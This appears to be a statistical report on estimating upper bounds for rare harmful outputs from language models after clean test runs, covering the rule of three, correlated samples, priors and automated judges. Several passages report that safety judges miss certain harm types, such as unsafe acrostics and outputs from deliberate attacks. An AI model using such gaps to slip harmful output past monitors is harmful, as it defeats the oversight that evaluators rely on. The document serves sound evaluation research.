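# Bounding the rate of rare harmful outputs when every test run was clean

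## What a series of clean runs leaves unknown

Developers test AI systems before release by running them many times and checking the outputs for harm. When the harm is rare, they can easily find no harmful outputs, and they must then decide what they can conclude about the true rate. Medical statisticians worked on this question long before language models existed. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe the general case, in which someone needs a probability for an event that could conceivably happen but has not yet happened in the available data. The problem arises for a surgeon with a perfect record or an airline that has never had a fatality.

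Suppose a developer has run a system 10,000 times without recording a harmful output, and the system is about to serve 1,000,000 uses. The true rate of harmful outputs may still be above zero. If it were one in every 100,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs would come out clean about 90% of the time, and the million uses would yield about ten harmful outputs. This could happen even if the test was run correctly, because 10,000 runs are too few to reliably detect a rate that low.

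The gap between 10,000 test runs and 1,000,000 uses is modest by industry standards, because a million uses is a small deployment. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. They point out that scale alone can expose failures that testing missed, even when the test inputs match the real ones.

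Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons that a complication absent from one series of operations can still occur in a later one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this directly by putting 313 harmful questions to five small open language models. They first took one answer per question, with the model choosing the most probable next word at every step, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions when it gave a single answer, but 74.0% of the questions produced at least one harmful response over 10,000 answers. For Olmo-3-7B, which had the lowest rate of harmful single answers, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

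Some of that rise may be scoring error, since a program judged the answers and even one mistake in 10,000 would show up at that volume. The questions also all asked for something harmful, so the percentages can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary traffic. Still, it seems clear that many questions that looked safe on one try carried a low risk that showed up only when they were asked repeatedly.

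### How likely a clean test is at each rate

A trial is one unit of testing, such as a single response or conversation. A clean run is a trial in which the tester recorded no harmful output, and n is the number of trials when all of them were clean. The harm rate, p, is the unknown probability that a trial produces a harmful output.

The harm rate is an average over all the inputs that the system might receive. A rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every input carries that small risk, or that one input in 100,000 fails every time and the rest never fail. As long as each trial draws a fresh input at random, both kinds of system have the same chance of passing the test, so a clean record can't distinguish them. The difference matters because, in the second kind of system, anyone who found a bad input could produce a harmful output every time they used it.

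Trials are independent when the result of one does not change the probabilities for the others. The probability that independent trials are all clean is the product of their separate probabilities. If p is the harm rate, one trial is clean with probability 1 − p, two are both clean with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This last expression is called the likelihood when it is treated as a function of p with the test record held fixed. It gives the probability that a system with harm rate p would have produced the record the tester saw.

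The formula fails if the trials are not independent. If a system always gives the same output to the same prompt, a tester who runs one prompt 10,000 times has run only one trial. Partial dependence is common in practice because testers often write prompts from a modest number of templates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that such clustering raises the chance of a clean test at any given harm rate, so a clean record is weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests.

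For independent trials and n = 10,000, the likelihood takes these values:

| Harm rate p | Chance that 10,000 trials are all clean | Expected failures in 1,000,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.0% | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.5% | 10 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60.7% | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.8% | 100 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 13.5% | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000 |

The likelihood is highest at p = 0 and stays close to that maximum until p reaches about 1 in 100,000. It falls to one half a little before 1 in 10,000 and is close to zero by 1 in 1,000, since a system with that harm rate would pass the test about once in 22,000 attempts. For small p the likelihood is very nearly e^(−np), so the shape of the curve depends almost entirely on the product np. The curve is flat while np is far below 1 and close to zero once np is more than a few units.

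The test can therefore distinguish high harm rates from low ones, but it can barely distinguish low rates from each other. A clean record is about 22,000 times more probable at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000,000 than at 1 in 1,000, so an assessor who sees one can nearly rule out the higher rate. But it is only 1.09 times more probable at 1 in 1,000,000 than at 1 in 100,000. That gives the assessor almost no reason to prefer one of these rates to the other, although the lower rate means about one failure in the next million uses and the higher rate means about ten.

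Kaur makes the general point that clean results become less informative as the harm becomes rarer. Kaur measures this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record at a higher harm rate divided by its probability at a lower one. A ratio of 1 is no evidence for either rate. For a clean test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public benchmark AdvBench, the ratio between a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and half that rate is 0.77. In the running example, the ratio between 1 in 100,000 and half that rate is about 0.95, even though the test is nearly twenty times larger.

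More testing can rule out lower harm rates, but some rates will always be too low for a series of clean runs to tell apart. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain repeated sampling as computationally infeasible for harm rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. At 1 in 100,000, the obstacle is probably cost, since a few hundred thousand trials would usually turn up a failure. A tester would need billions of trials at 1 in a billion.

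### From the likelihood to a probability for the rate

The 36.8% in the row for 1 in 10,000 is the chance that a system with that harm rate passes the test. This differs from the chance that a system which has passed the test has that harm rate. To calculate the second chance, an assessor must also say how plausible each rate was before the test.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose, artificially, that the assessor thinks only two harm rates are possible, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and before testing gives each a probability of 50%. These two probabilities are the prior. After 10,000 clean runs, the assessor multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood:

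- for 1 in 10,000: 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.184
- for 1 in 100,000: 0.5 × 0.905 = 0.452

The two products add up to 0.636. By Bayes' rule, dividing each product by that sum gives the posterior, or the probabilities after the test, which are 29% for the higher rate and 71% for the lower. The clean runs have therefore shifted belief only modestly toward the lower rate.

The assessor can use the posterior to calculate a predictive probability, which is the probability of a future result averaged over the rates that remain possible. The predictive probability of a harmful output on the next trial is 0.29 × 1/10,000 + 0.71 × 1/100,000, or about 1 in 28,000. About four fifths of this comes from the higher rate, even though the assessor now considers it the less likely of the two.

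An upper bound is a value that the harm rate is said not to exceed, at a stated level such as 95%. In this example the lower rate has only 71% of the posterior probability, so the 95% bound must be the higher rate, 1 in 10,000. But the bound depends on the assessor's starting probabilities. If the assessor had given the lower rate 90% at the start instead of 50%, its posterior probability would have been almost 96%, and the same 10,000 clean runs would have supported a bound of 1 in 100,000. If the candidate rates had instead been 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, at even odds, the clean runs would have lowered the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 48%.

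### Three questions about the same record

People who ask how safe a system is after a clean test may want any of three different numbers, and giving them the wrong one causes a good deal of confusion.

Readers may want the best single estimate of the harm rate. If that means the rate with the highest likelihood, the estimate is zero after any number of clean runs. It is a poor summary of a clean record because it doesn't reflect how much testing took place.

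They may instead want an upper bound on the failure rate, which does depend on the amount of testing. The usual shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the 95% bound at about 3/n after n clean runs, or 3 in 10,000 in the running example. If the true rate equaled that bound, the million uses would produce about 300 failures, but the actual number could be far lower or zero.

An assessor may instead want the chance of any failure in future use, which depends on how much use there will be. For a known harm rate p and m independent uses, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^m. When p is unknown, the assessor averages this quantity over the posterior for p. It is easy to confuse the chance of a failure with the expected number of failures. Angell and colleagues do so in a footnote about a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of harm.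 The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one is about 63%. The two figures are close only when both are small.

What counts as a safety failure in deployment can also differ from what counted as one in the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations in which an AI agent attempts the separate steps of a dangerous task and fails each time. These results are evidence about single attempts, but the worry in deployment is repeated attempts, and an agent that keeps its progress after each failure is more likely to finish than one that has to start again.

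Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which the choice between these numbers mattered to one of them, James Smith. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The programme had recorded no false positives, so estimating the false-positive rate was a zero-numerator problem, and the parents needed to know how likely it was that their daughter was ill. The probability was 100% using the best-fitting false-positive rate of zero, about 2% using the 95% upper bound from the rule of three, and about 5% using the predictive probability of a false positive, which was about 1 in 14,000 under the prior that Winkler and colleagues had assessed.

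In this case, the upper bound made the illness seem less likely than the evidence warranted, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analyst should report the whole posterior instead of a deliberately pessimistic summary. That advice is persuasive when the rate feeds into a further calculation, as it did here. It is less clearly right for a developer who only needs an upper bound on the harm rate, and it requires a prior that the analyst can justify.

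None of these numbers has a clear meaning until the assessor defines what counts as a trial and a failure, so this report starts with those definitions. It then covers the bound that needs no prior, priors spread over the possible rates, priors that put some weight on a rate of exactly zero, and whether any single rule for learning from clean runs is the correct one. After that, it covers the step from test to deployment, the evidence that a count of failures leaves out, and how to decide how many clean runs are enough.

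## Define the trial, the failure and the judge before counting

The 10,000 clean runs in the running example could be 10,000 prompts with one response each, 1,000 prompts with ten responses each, or 500 long conversations with 10,000 responses in total. These tests support very different bounds. The result also depends on what the tester counted as harmful and who checked the outputs, so an assessor has to settle these points before putting n into a formula.

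### Responses, prompts, conversations and campaigns

The simplest trial is a single response. The harm rate is then the share of responses that are harmful, which a developer needs in order to predict how many harmful responses users will receive.

A tester can instead treat each prompt as one trial and count it as a failure if any of several responses to the prompt is harmful. This usually gives a higher rate. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 42,000 responses by several models to 6,000 prompts. About 3.6% of the responses were harmful, but 8.5% of the prompts got a harmful response from at least one model.

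The rate per prompt also rises with the number of tries, as Angell and colleagues found, but the average rate per response does not. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two small open models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark based on risk categories in regulations and policies. They ran each prompt five times in one run and 150 times in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses was nearly unchanged (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of prompts rose from 84 to 290. The share of failing prompts is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries per prompt.

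Keita Broadwater's earlier paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), concludes that a few tries per prompt systematically underestimate the risk of failure. This is true of the chance that a prompt will ever fail, but not of the average failure rate per response, because extra tries make that estimate less noisy without changing its expected value.

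For systems that act over many steps, the natural trial is often a whole conversation or session. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that agents call tools, change their surroundings and adapt to intermediate results, so a harmful outcome may come from a sequence of steps that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes a test in which the company ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behavior.

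The unit of testing should match the unit of deployment. Suppose each of the million uses in the running example is a conversation with 20 responses, but the tester counted single responses. The chance that a conversation contains a harmful response can be up to 20 times the rate per response, so a bound of 3 in 10,000 responses becomes a bound of 6 in 1,000 conversations, or up to 6,000 bad conversations in the million. This bound holds only if the tester sampled responses from every stage of realistic conversations, because the twentieth response may be riskier than the first.

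In red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harm, the trial can be an entire campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last response, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. This way of counting makes samples tiny. Five clean campaigns give a 95% upper bound of about 45% on the chance that such a campaign succeeds.

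A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it is much more likely to succeed against a dangerous system than against an acceptable one. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against a dangerous system and a 10% chance against an acceptable one, so it is nine times as likely to fail if the system is acceptable. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean trials to provide equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000.

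### An ambiguous count in the Claude 2 model card

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how a report can leave the trial unclear. According to Kaur, Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and found four cases in which its response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the failure rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

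But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its responses was harmful, the four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. A deployment forecast needs the rate per response because users receive individual responses.

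The card adds that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. This suggests that failures were concentrated in particular prompts, which also affects how much evidence a clean record provides.

### How correlation shrinks a sample

Responses to the same prompt tend to have the same outcome because some prompts are riskier than others. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 when responses to one prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 when all responses to a prompt have the same outcome. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that a second response to a prompt is harmful, given that the first was.

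The usual correction is the design effect, which compares the variance of a correlated sample with that of an independent one. Suppose a tester takes m responses to each prompt and scores each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is clean. A single score has variance p(1 − p), so the total for m independent responses has variance m × p(1 − p). With correlation, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of responses adds another ρ × p(1 − p). The variance of the total is then:

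m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by it gives an effective sample size. For 1,000 prompts with ten responses each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 10,000 responses carry about as much information as 10,000/1.9 ≈ 5,263 independent trials. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 5.7 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

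The same formula applies to different prompts written from one template. In an example from Kaur, a tester writes 25 prompts from each template and ρ is again 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the test's effective sample size is 29% of its nominal size.

This correction is only approximate because it comes from the variance of the number of failures, whereas a bound from a clean record depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Two patterns of risk can give the same variance but different probabilities of a clean record. Kaur calls the substitution a first-order heuristic and recommends modeling the dependence directly, for instance with a beta-binomial model.

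In a beta-binomial model, each prompt's failure probability is a random draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The analyst chooses the curve with mean p and a spread that matches ρ. With θ = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the chance that all m responses to one prompt are clean is the product of 1 − pθ/(θ + j) for j from 0 to m − 1. Raising this to the power of the number of prompts gives the chance of a clean test, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%.

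In the example, θ is 9 and the chance of a clean test is close to e^(−7,000p), so the record is equivalent to about 7,000 independent trials and the bound is 4.3 in 10,000. The bound based on the design effect was somewhat too high.

If ρ really is 0.1, an assessor who counts the 10,000 responses as 5,263 independent trials is being cautious, whatever the pattern of rare failures. A clean record is least informative when a few prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail. Ten responses to one of the failing prompts contain one failure on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is only 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Even in this case, the 10,000 responses are worth about 6,500 independent trials.

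### A bound that holds for any correlation

An assessor who doesn't know ρ can count prompts instead of responses. Let r be the probability that a randomly drawn prompt produces at least one harmful response in ten tries. If the tester drew the 1,000 prompts independently, they are 1,000 independent trials, each with failure probability r. All were clean, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on r of about 3 in 1,000.

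The harm rate p is the chance that the first response to a randomly drawn prompt is harmful. Whenever that response is harmful, the prompt counts as a failure, so p cannot be greater than r. The bound of 3 in 1,000 on r therefore also applies to p, however the ten responses to a prompt are related.

The resulting bound is ten times as high as the one for 10,000 independent trials. If ρ were 1, the assessor could not tighten it, because the last nine responses to each prompt would add no information. The prompts must also be independent. If the tester wrote all 1,000 from 50 independently chosen templates, the same argument gives only 50 trials and a bound of about 6%.

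A tester who wants the lowest possible bound on the average harm rate is therefore better off using a fixed number of runs on new prompts than on repeats of old ones. Repetition is more useful for finding out which prompts can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater found that of the 4,923 prompts that looked safe after five responses from Qwen, 790 (16.0%) failed at least once in the separate run of 150.

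### Finding a value for ρ

An assessor cannot estimate the correlation ρ from a clean record, because the formula divides by the variance of the outcomes, which is zero when every outcome is the same. The value has to come from a test with some failures, such as a test of an earlier version of the system or of a milder, more common kind of failure.

The example's ρ of 0.1 may be too low for repeated responses from a language model. Broadwater and Broadwater don't report ρ, but fitting a beta-binomial model to their counts gives about 0.6 for Qwen and between 0.4 and 0.5 for Gemma. With ρ = 0.5 and ten responses per prompt, the design effect is 5.5. The 10,000 responses would then be equivalent to about 1,800 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 16.5 in 10,000.

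These values may not apply to other systems or to ordinary traffic, since the prompts came from a safety benchmark and both models were small. Broadwater and Broadwater also used a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and a low setting makes repeated responses more alike.

To measure the effect of temperature, Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. This produced 20 responses per request from each model and 70,080 in total. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. The label changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature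 1.

At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most probable next word and so repeat itself exactly. In practice, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to only 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 18%. Larsen attributes the variation to small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations. Repeated responses at this setting can therefore differ, but they are still far from fresh trials.

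Requests that failed at all in Larsen's test tended to fail often. For the 454 request-model pairs that produced at least one compliant response, a user would typically need about two tries to get one. This fits with a high ρ, although 20 responses are too few to reveal most requests that get a compliant response less than once in a hundred tries.

### What counts as a failure

The same responses can produce different failure rates under different definitions of failure. When Larsen rescored the responses with only two labels, an average of 17.8% of requests had inconsistent results if partial compliance counted as compliance, but 11.4% did if it counted as refusal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, counts a response as harmful if the model tried to help with a harmful request, even if its instructions would not work. A developer concerned only with practical damage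 would count fewer failures.

When every test run was clean, a broad definition of failure is the safer choice. If no response was partly compliant, then none was fully compliant, so the bound also covers the narrower definition. A bound on full compliance alone would not cover partial compliance. Kaur adds that a judge who also flags borderline responses can raise the rate enough to measure it with a test of feasible size.

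Testers also need a rule for runs that produce no usable output. Broadwater and Broadwater counted 40 failed generations as not unsafe in the five-response run for Gemma. This hardly matters among more than 28,000 responses, but if 500 of 10,000 runs ended in an error, a tester should not count those 500 as clean. Removing them leaves 9,500 trials and assumes that the errors were unrelated to whether the response would have been harmful.

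### Harmful outputs that the judge misses

The judge is the person or program that decides whether an output counts as harmful. If the true rate of harmful outputs is p and the judge catches a share s of them, the rate of recorded failures is s × p. A clean record gives an upper bound B on this lower rate, so the bound on p is B/s. If the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs, a bound of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3.75 in 10,000. Including the design effect for ρ = 0.1 raises it to about 7 in 10,000.

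| How the tester obtained 10,000 clean responses | Equivalent independent trials | Bound if the judge catches everything | Bound if the judge catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent prompts, one response each | 10,000 | 3.0 in 10,000 | 3.8 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 prompts, ten responses each, ρ = 0.1 | 5,263 | 5.7 in 10,000 | 7.1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 prompts, ten responses each, ρ = 0.5 | 1,818 | 16.5 in 10,000 | 20.6 in 10,000 |
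| 1,000 prompts, ten responses each, any ρ | 1,000 | 30.0 in 10,000 | 37.5 in 10,000 |

False alarms don't enter this calculation, because a record with no flagged outputs contains none. But a judge that flags nothing in 10,000 runs must rarely raise false alarms, and a threshold strict enough to achieve this may let more harmful outputs through. The tester should therefore measure s at the threshold used in the test. If a person reviews the flagged outputs and dismisses some of them, s must also account for harmful outputs the reviewer wrongly dismisses.

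One way to measure s is to plant known harmful outputs among those the judge scores. If the judge catches 160 of 200 planted outputs, the estimate of s is 0.8, but the true value could easily be a little lower. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in the final bound can allow a 2.5% chance of error for s and another 2.5% for the recorded failure rate. The lower limit for s is then about 0.74, and the bound for the example with ρ = 0.1 rises from 7 to about 9.5 in 10,000.

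*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tests that may contain some failures. It uses a small labeled set to estimate how often the judge catches harmful outputs and how often it raises false alarms, then makes the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty in both estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small set of trusted labels with a much larger set of the judge's labels to estimate the failure rate.

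The planted outputs need to resemble the harmful outputs that the tested system would produce. To test judges, *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) took some harmful responses from models without safety training. Such responses are easy to obtain, but they may be easier to recognize than a rare lapse by a well-trained system, which would make the estimate of s too high.

Checking the judge against human ratings can also overstate the share of failures it catches if the sample contains too many flagged outputs. In the check by Broadwater and Broadwater, one of the authors rated 200 responses, and the judge had caught 76% of those the author considered failures. But the judge had flagged 90 of the 200 responses (45%), compared with only 7.5% of Qwen's responses and 0.6% of Gemma's in the full experiment. The author considered 23 of the 110 passed responses to be failures. If the same share of all passed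 responses were failures, the judge would have caught only about a quarter of Qwen's failures. The passed responses in the sample may not have been typical, so the true figure is uncertain, but 76% is probably too high.

A judge's miss rate can also mislead if the denominator includes harmless responses. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that process audio, reports that its judge wrongly passed 3 of 500 responses and raised 43 false alarms. The 500 include harmless responses, so the judge caught less than 99.4% of the harmful ones. If 30 of the responses had been harmful, the judge would have caught 90% of them.

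High overall agreement between judges can hide a similar problem. Larsen had two judge models label 35,005 responses, and they agreed on 89.1%. Most of these were plain refusals. Of the 2,915 responses that Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled as compliance, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 940, or about a third, as refusals. Without human labels it is unclear which judge was right, but switching from one to the other could change whether a test counted as clean. Haiku's labels were also inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests at temperature 0, but for 9 of those requests Haiku did not give all five responses the same label.

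Judges seem to do worst on outputs from deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four judge models with human ratings of 6,642 outputs from four open models under several kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did only slightly better than chance. These results can't give a value for s, because people rated only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded easy refusals and any harmful outputs that judge had missed.

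The same study found that using several judges did not solve the problem, because they shared many of the same mistakes. Two judges that each miss 20% of harmful outputs would together miss only 4% if their errors were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same outputs. The tester should therefore measure s for the whole panel rather than calculate it from the members' individual scores.

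### When the judge misses a whole type of harm

A single value of s is an average over types of harm. It should be weighted by how often the system produces each type, but a clean test doesn't reveal those frequencies. Suppose a judge catches 95% of violent content but only 40% of dangerous financial advice. If all of the system's failures were dangerous financial advice, the correct divisor would be 0.4. An assessor who doesn't know the mix must use the lowest value for any type that matters. If the judge catches none of one type, s is zero for that type and the clean record puts no upper bound on its rate.

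Judges can miss some kinds of unsafe output more often than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are generally poor at recognizing unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognizing explicit harm such as violence. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tests seven judges on Chinese-language responses. It finds that all seven missed most of the unsafe acrostics (text in which the first letters or characters of the lines spell out a message), which was not apparent from their overall scores.

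Planted outputs can't reveal a type of harm that the tester didn't think to plant. Anthropic advises people who build evaluations to read a sample of transcripts by hand, which could reveal such a type. But the hand-read sample is itself a test, and its bound depends on its own size. If an expert reads 500 independent responses, chosen at random from the 10,000, and finds nothing harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harm that only the expert would recognize is about 6 in 1,000. That is twenty times the bound of 3 in 10,000 that the full test seemed to support.

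## Compute a bound without a prior

An assessor can get an upper bound from a clean record without first deciding how plausible each harm rate is. The assessor rules out every rate at which a clean record would have been very unlikely, usually meaning a chance below 5%. In the running example, this rules out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000, because a system with the lower rate would still produce a clean record 37% of the time. The upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean record is exactly 5%.

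### The exact bound and the rule of three

The chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to α, the chance of error that the assessor will accept, and solving for p gives the bound:

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero failures. Clopper and Pearson's method, published in 1934, works for any number of failures. After x failures, the bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing x or fewer failures is α. For 10,000 clean runs and α = 0.05, the bound is 2.9953 in 10,000.

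The rule of three approximates this formula. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives it by taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(α). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about −ln(α)/n. Since ln(0.05) is −2.996, the 95% bound is about 3/n. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n, or 4.6 in 10,000 in the running example.

Some reports use 3.7/n and also call it a 95% bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson method to the chance that a model responds harmfully to a fixed prompt. It uses a two-sided interval, which allows an error of α/2 at each end. With no failures, the upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n at the 95% level. But the lower end is zero, which can't be too high, so half the error allowance goes unused. GraphPad's statistics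 software manual explains, in *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, that such an interval gives 97.5% confidence.

The exact formula also gives the number of clean runs needed for a chosen bound:

| Upper bound on the harm rate | Clean runs needed at 95% | Clean runs needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
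| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more clean runs, and making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many. To show at 95% confidence that the million uses would produce no more than one harmful output on average, the developer would need about three million clean runs. All these figures assume independent trials, so a tester who repeated prompts has to set n to the equivalent number of independent trials.

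### How the rule spread through medicine

Louis published a note on the zero-failure bound in 1981. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule of three to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler and colleagues retell one of its examples. Radiologists knew that an old contrast agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent then described 167 patients, none of whom had such a reaction.

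The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If both agents had the same risk, a group of 167 patients would have no reactions about 78% of the time. The study was therefore too small to compare the agents, and the higher figure doesn't suggest that the new one is worse.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series had recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, and the highest implies a series of only about 25 patients. They concluded that it was premature or even irresponsible to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single study.

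They recommend the 3/n approximation for n above 30, though it is still close at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact bound is 14%. It is much less accurate for the handful of trials in a typical red-teaming exercise. After five clean campaigns, it gives 60%, but the exact bound is 45%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, proposes 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which is within about 1% of the exact bound from n = 3 upward.

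### What 95% confidence promises

A 95% confidence bound comes from a procedure that gives a correct bound in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever the true harm rate. A repetition means running the whole test again and calculating a new bound from the new results, which may include failures.

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000. A clean test of 10,000 runs gives a bound of 3 in 10,000, and any failures would only raise it, so the procedure is right every time. If the true rate is 4 in 10,000, the bound is too low only when the test is clean, because a single failure would raise it to 4.7 in 10,000. At that rate, 1.8% of tests are clean, so the procedure is right 98.2% of the time. The chance of error is close to 5% at some rates, such as those just above 3 in 10,000, but never exceeds 5%.

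*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the matching result for a lower bound on the success rate of AI agents. The guarantee holds for any number of trials and any true rate. It is conservative because the number of successes must be a whole number, so the error can't be set to exactly 5%.

The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound across all tests, not the probability that the harm rate is below the bound after a clean test. Suppose developers test 10,000 systems with 10,000 runs each, and 9,900 of the systems have a harm rate of 4 in 10,000 while the other 100 have a rate of 1 in 100,000. About 181 of the worse systems and 90 of the better ones will have a clean record. The bound is wrong for only those 181 systems, or 1.8% of the total, which is well within the 5% the procedure allows. But two thirds of the systems with a clean record have a harm rate above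 the bound.

If most of the systems had been very safe, the bound would have been right for nearly all of those that passed. So the probability that the bound is right after a clean test depends on how safe the systems were to begin with, which is what a prior describes.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) named the mistaken reading the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. A researcher writes in the Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?* that colleagues often find it one of the hardest points to accept.

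The mistaken reading gives the right number under one prior. A Beta(a,b) prior gives each rate p a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), which for Beta(1,0) is 1/(1 − p). This prior is improper, meaning the area under its curve is infinite. But multiplying it by the likelihood (1 − p)^n gives (1 − p)^(n−1), which has a finite area and is proportional to the density of a Beta(1,n) posterior. The posterior probability that the harm rate exceeds B is then (1 − B)^n, and setting this to 5% gives exactly the Clopper-Pearson bound.

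Someone who reads the 95% confidence bound as a 95% probability that the harm rate is below it is therefore reasoning as if they had started from a Beta(1,0) prior. That prior gives slightly more weight to a harm rate between 10% and 20% than to one below 10%. Few developers would believe this about a system they were about to release, so the match with this prior does little to justify the mistaken reading.

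### Why other standard formulas give other answers

Most introductory textbooks use the normal distribution to calculate the interval as f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n), where f is the observed failure rate and n is the number of runs. When f is zero, the square root is also zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero whether there were ten runs or 10,000. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997), in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals…*, warn that the common approximate methods can't handle a record with no events, and recommend the exact binomial calculation.

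The Wilson interval avoids the collapse because it calculates the spread from each candidate rate p instead of the observed rate f. It keeps every p that differs from f by at most z × √(p(1 − p)/n), where z depends on the confidence level. When f is zero, the largest such p is z²/(n + z²). In the running example, the two-sided 95% version (z = 1.96) gives 3.8 in 10,000, and the one-sided version (z = 1.645) gives 2.7 in 10,000. The one-sided bound is slightly too low for 95% confidence, since a system with a harm rate of 2.7 in 10,000 would pass the test 6.7% of the time, which is above the 5% limit.

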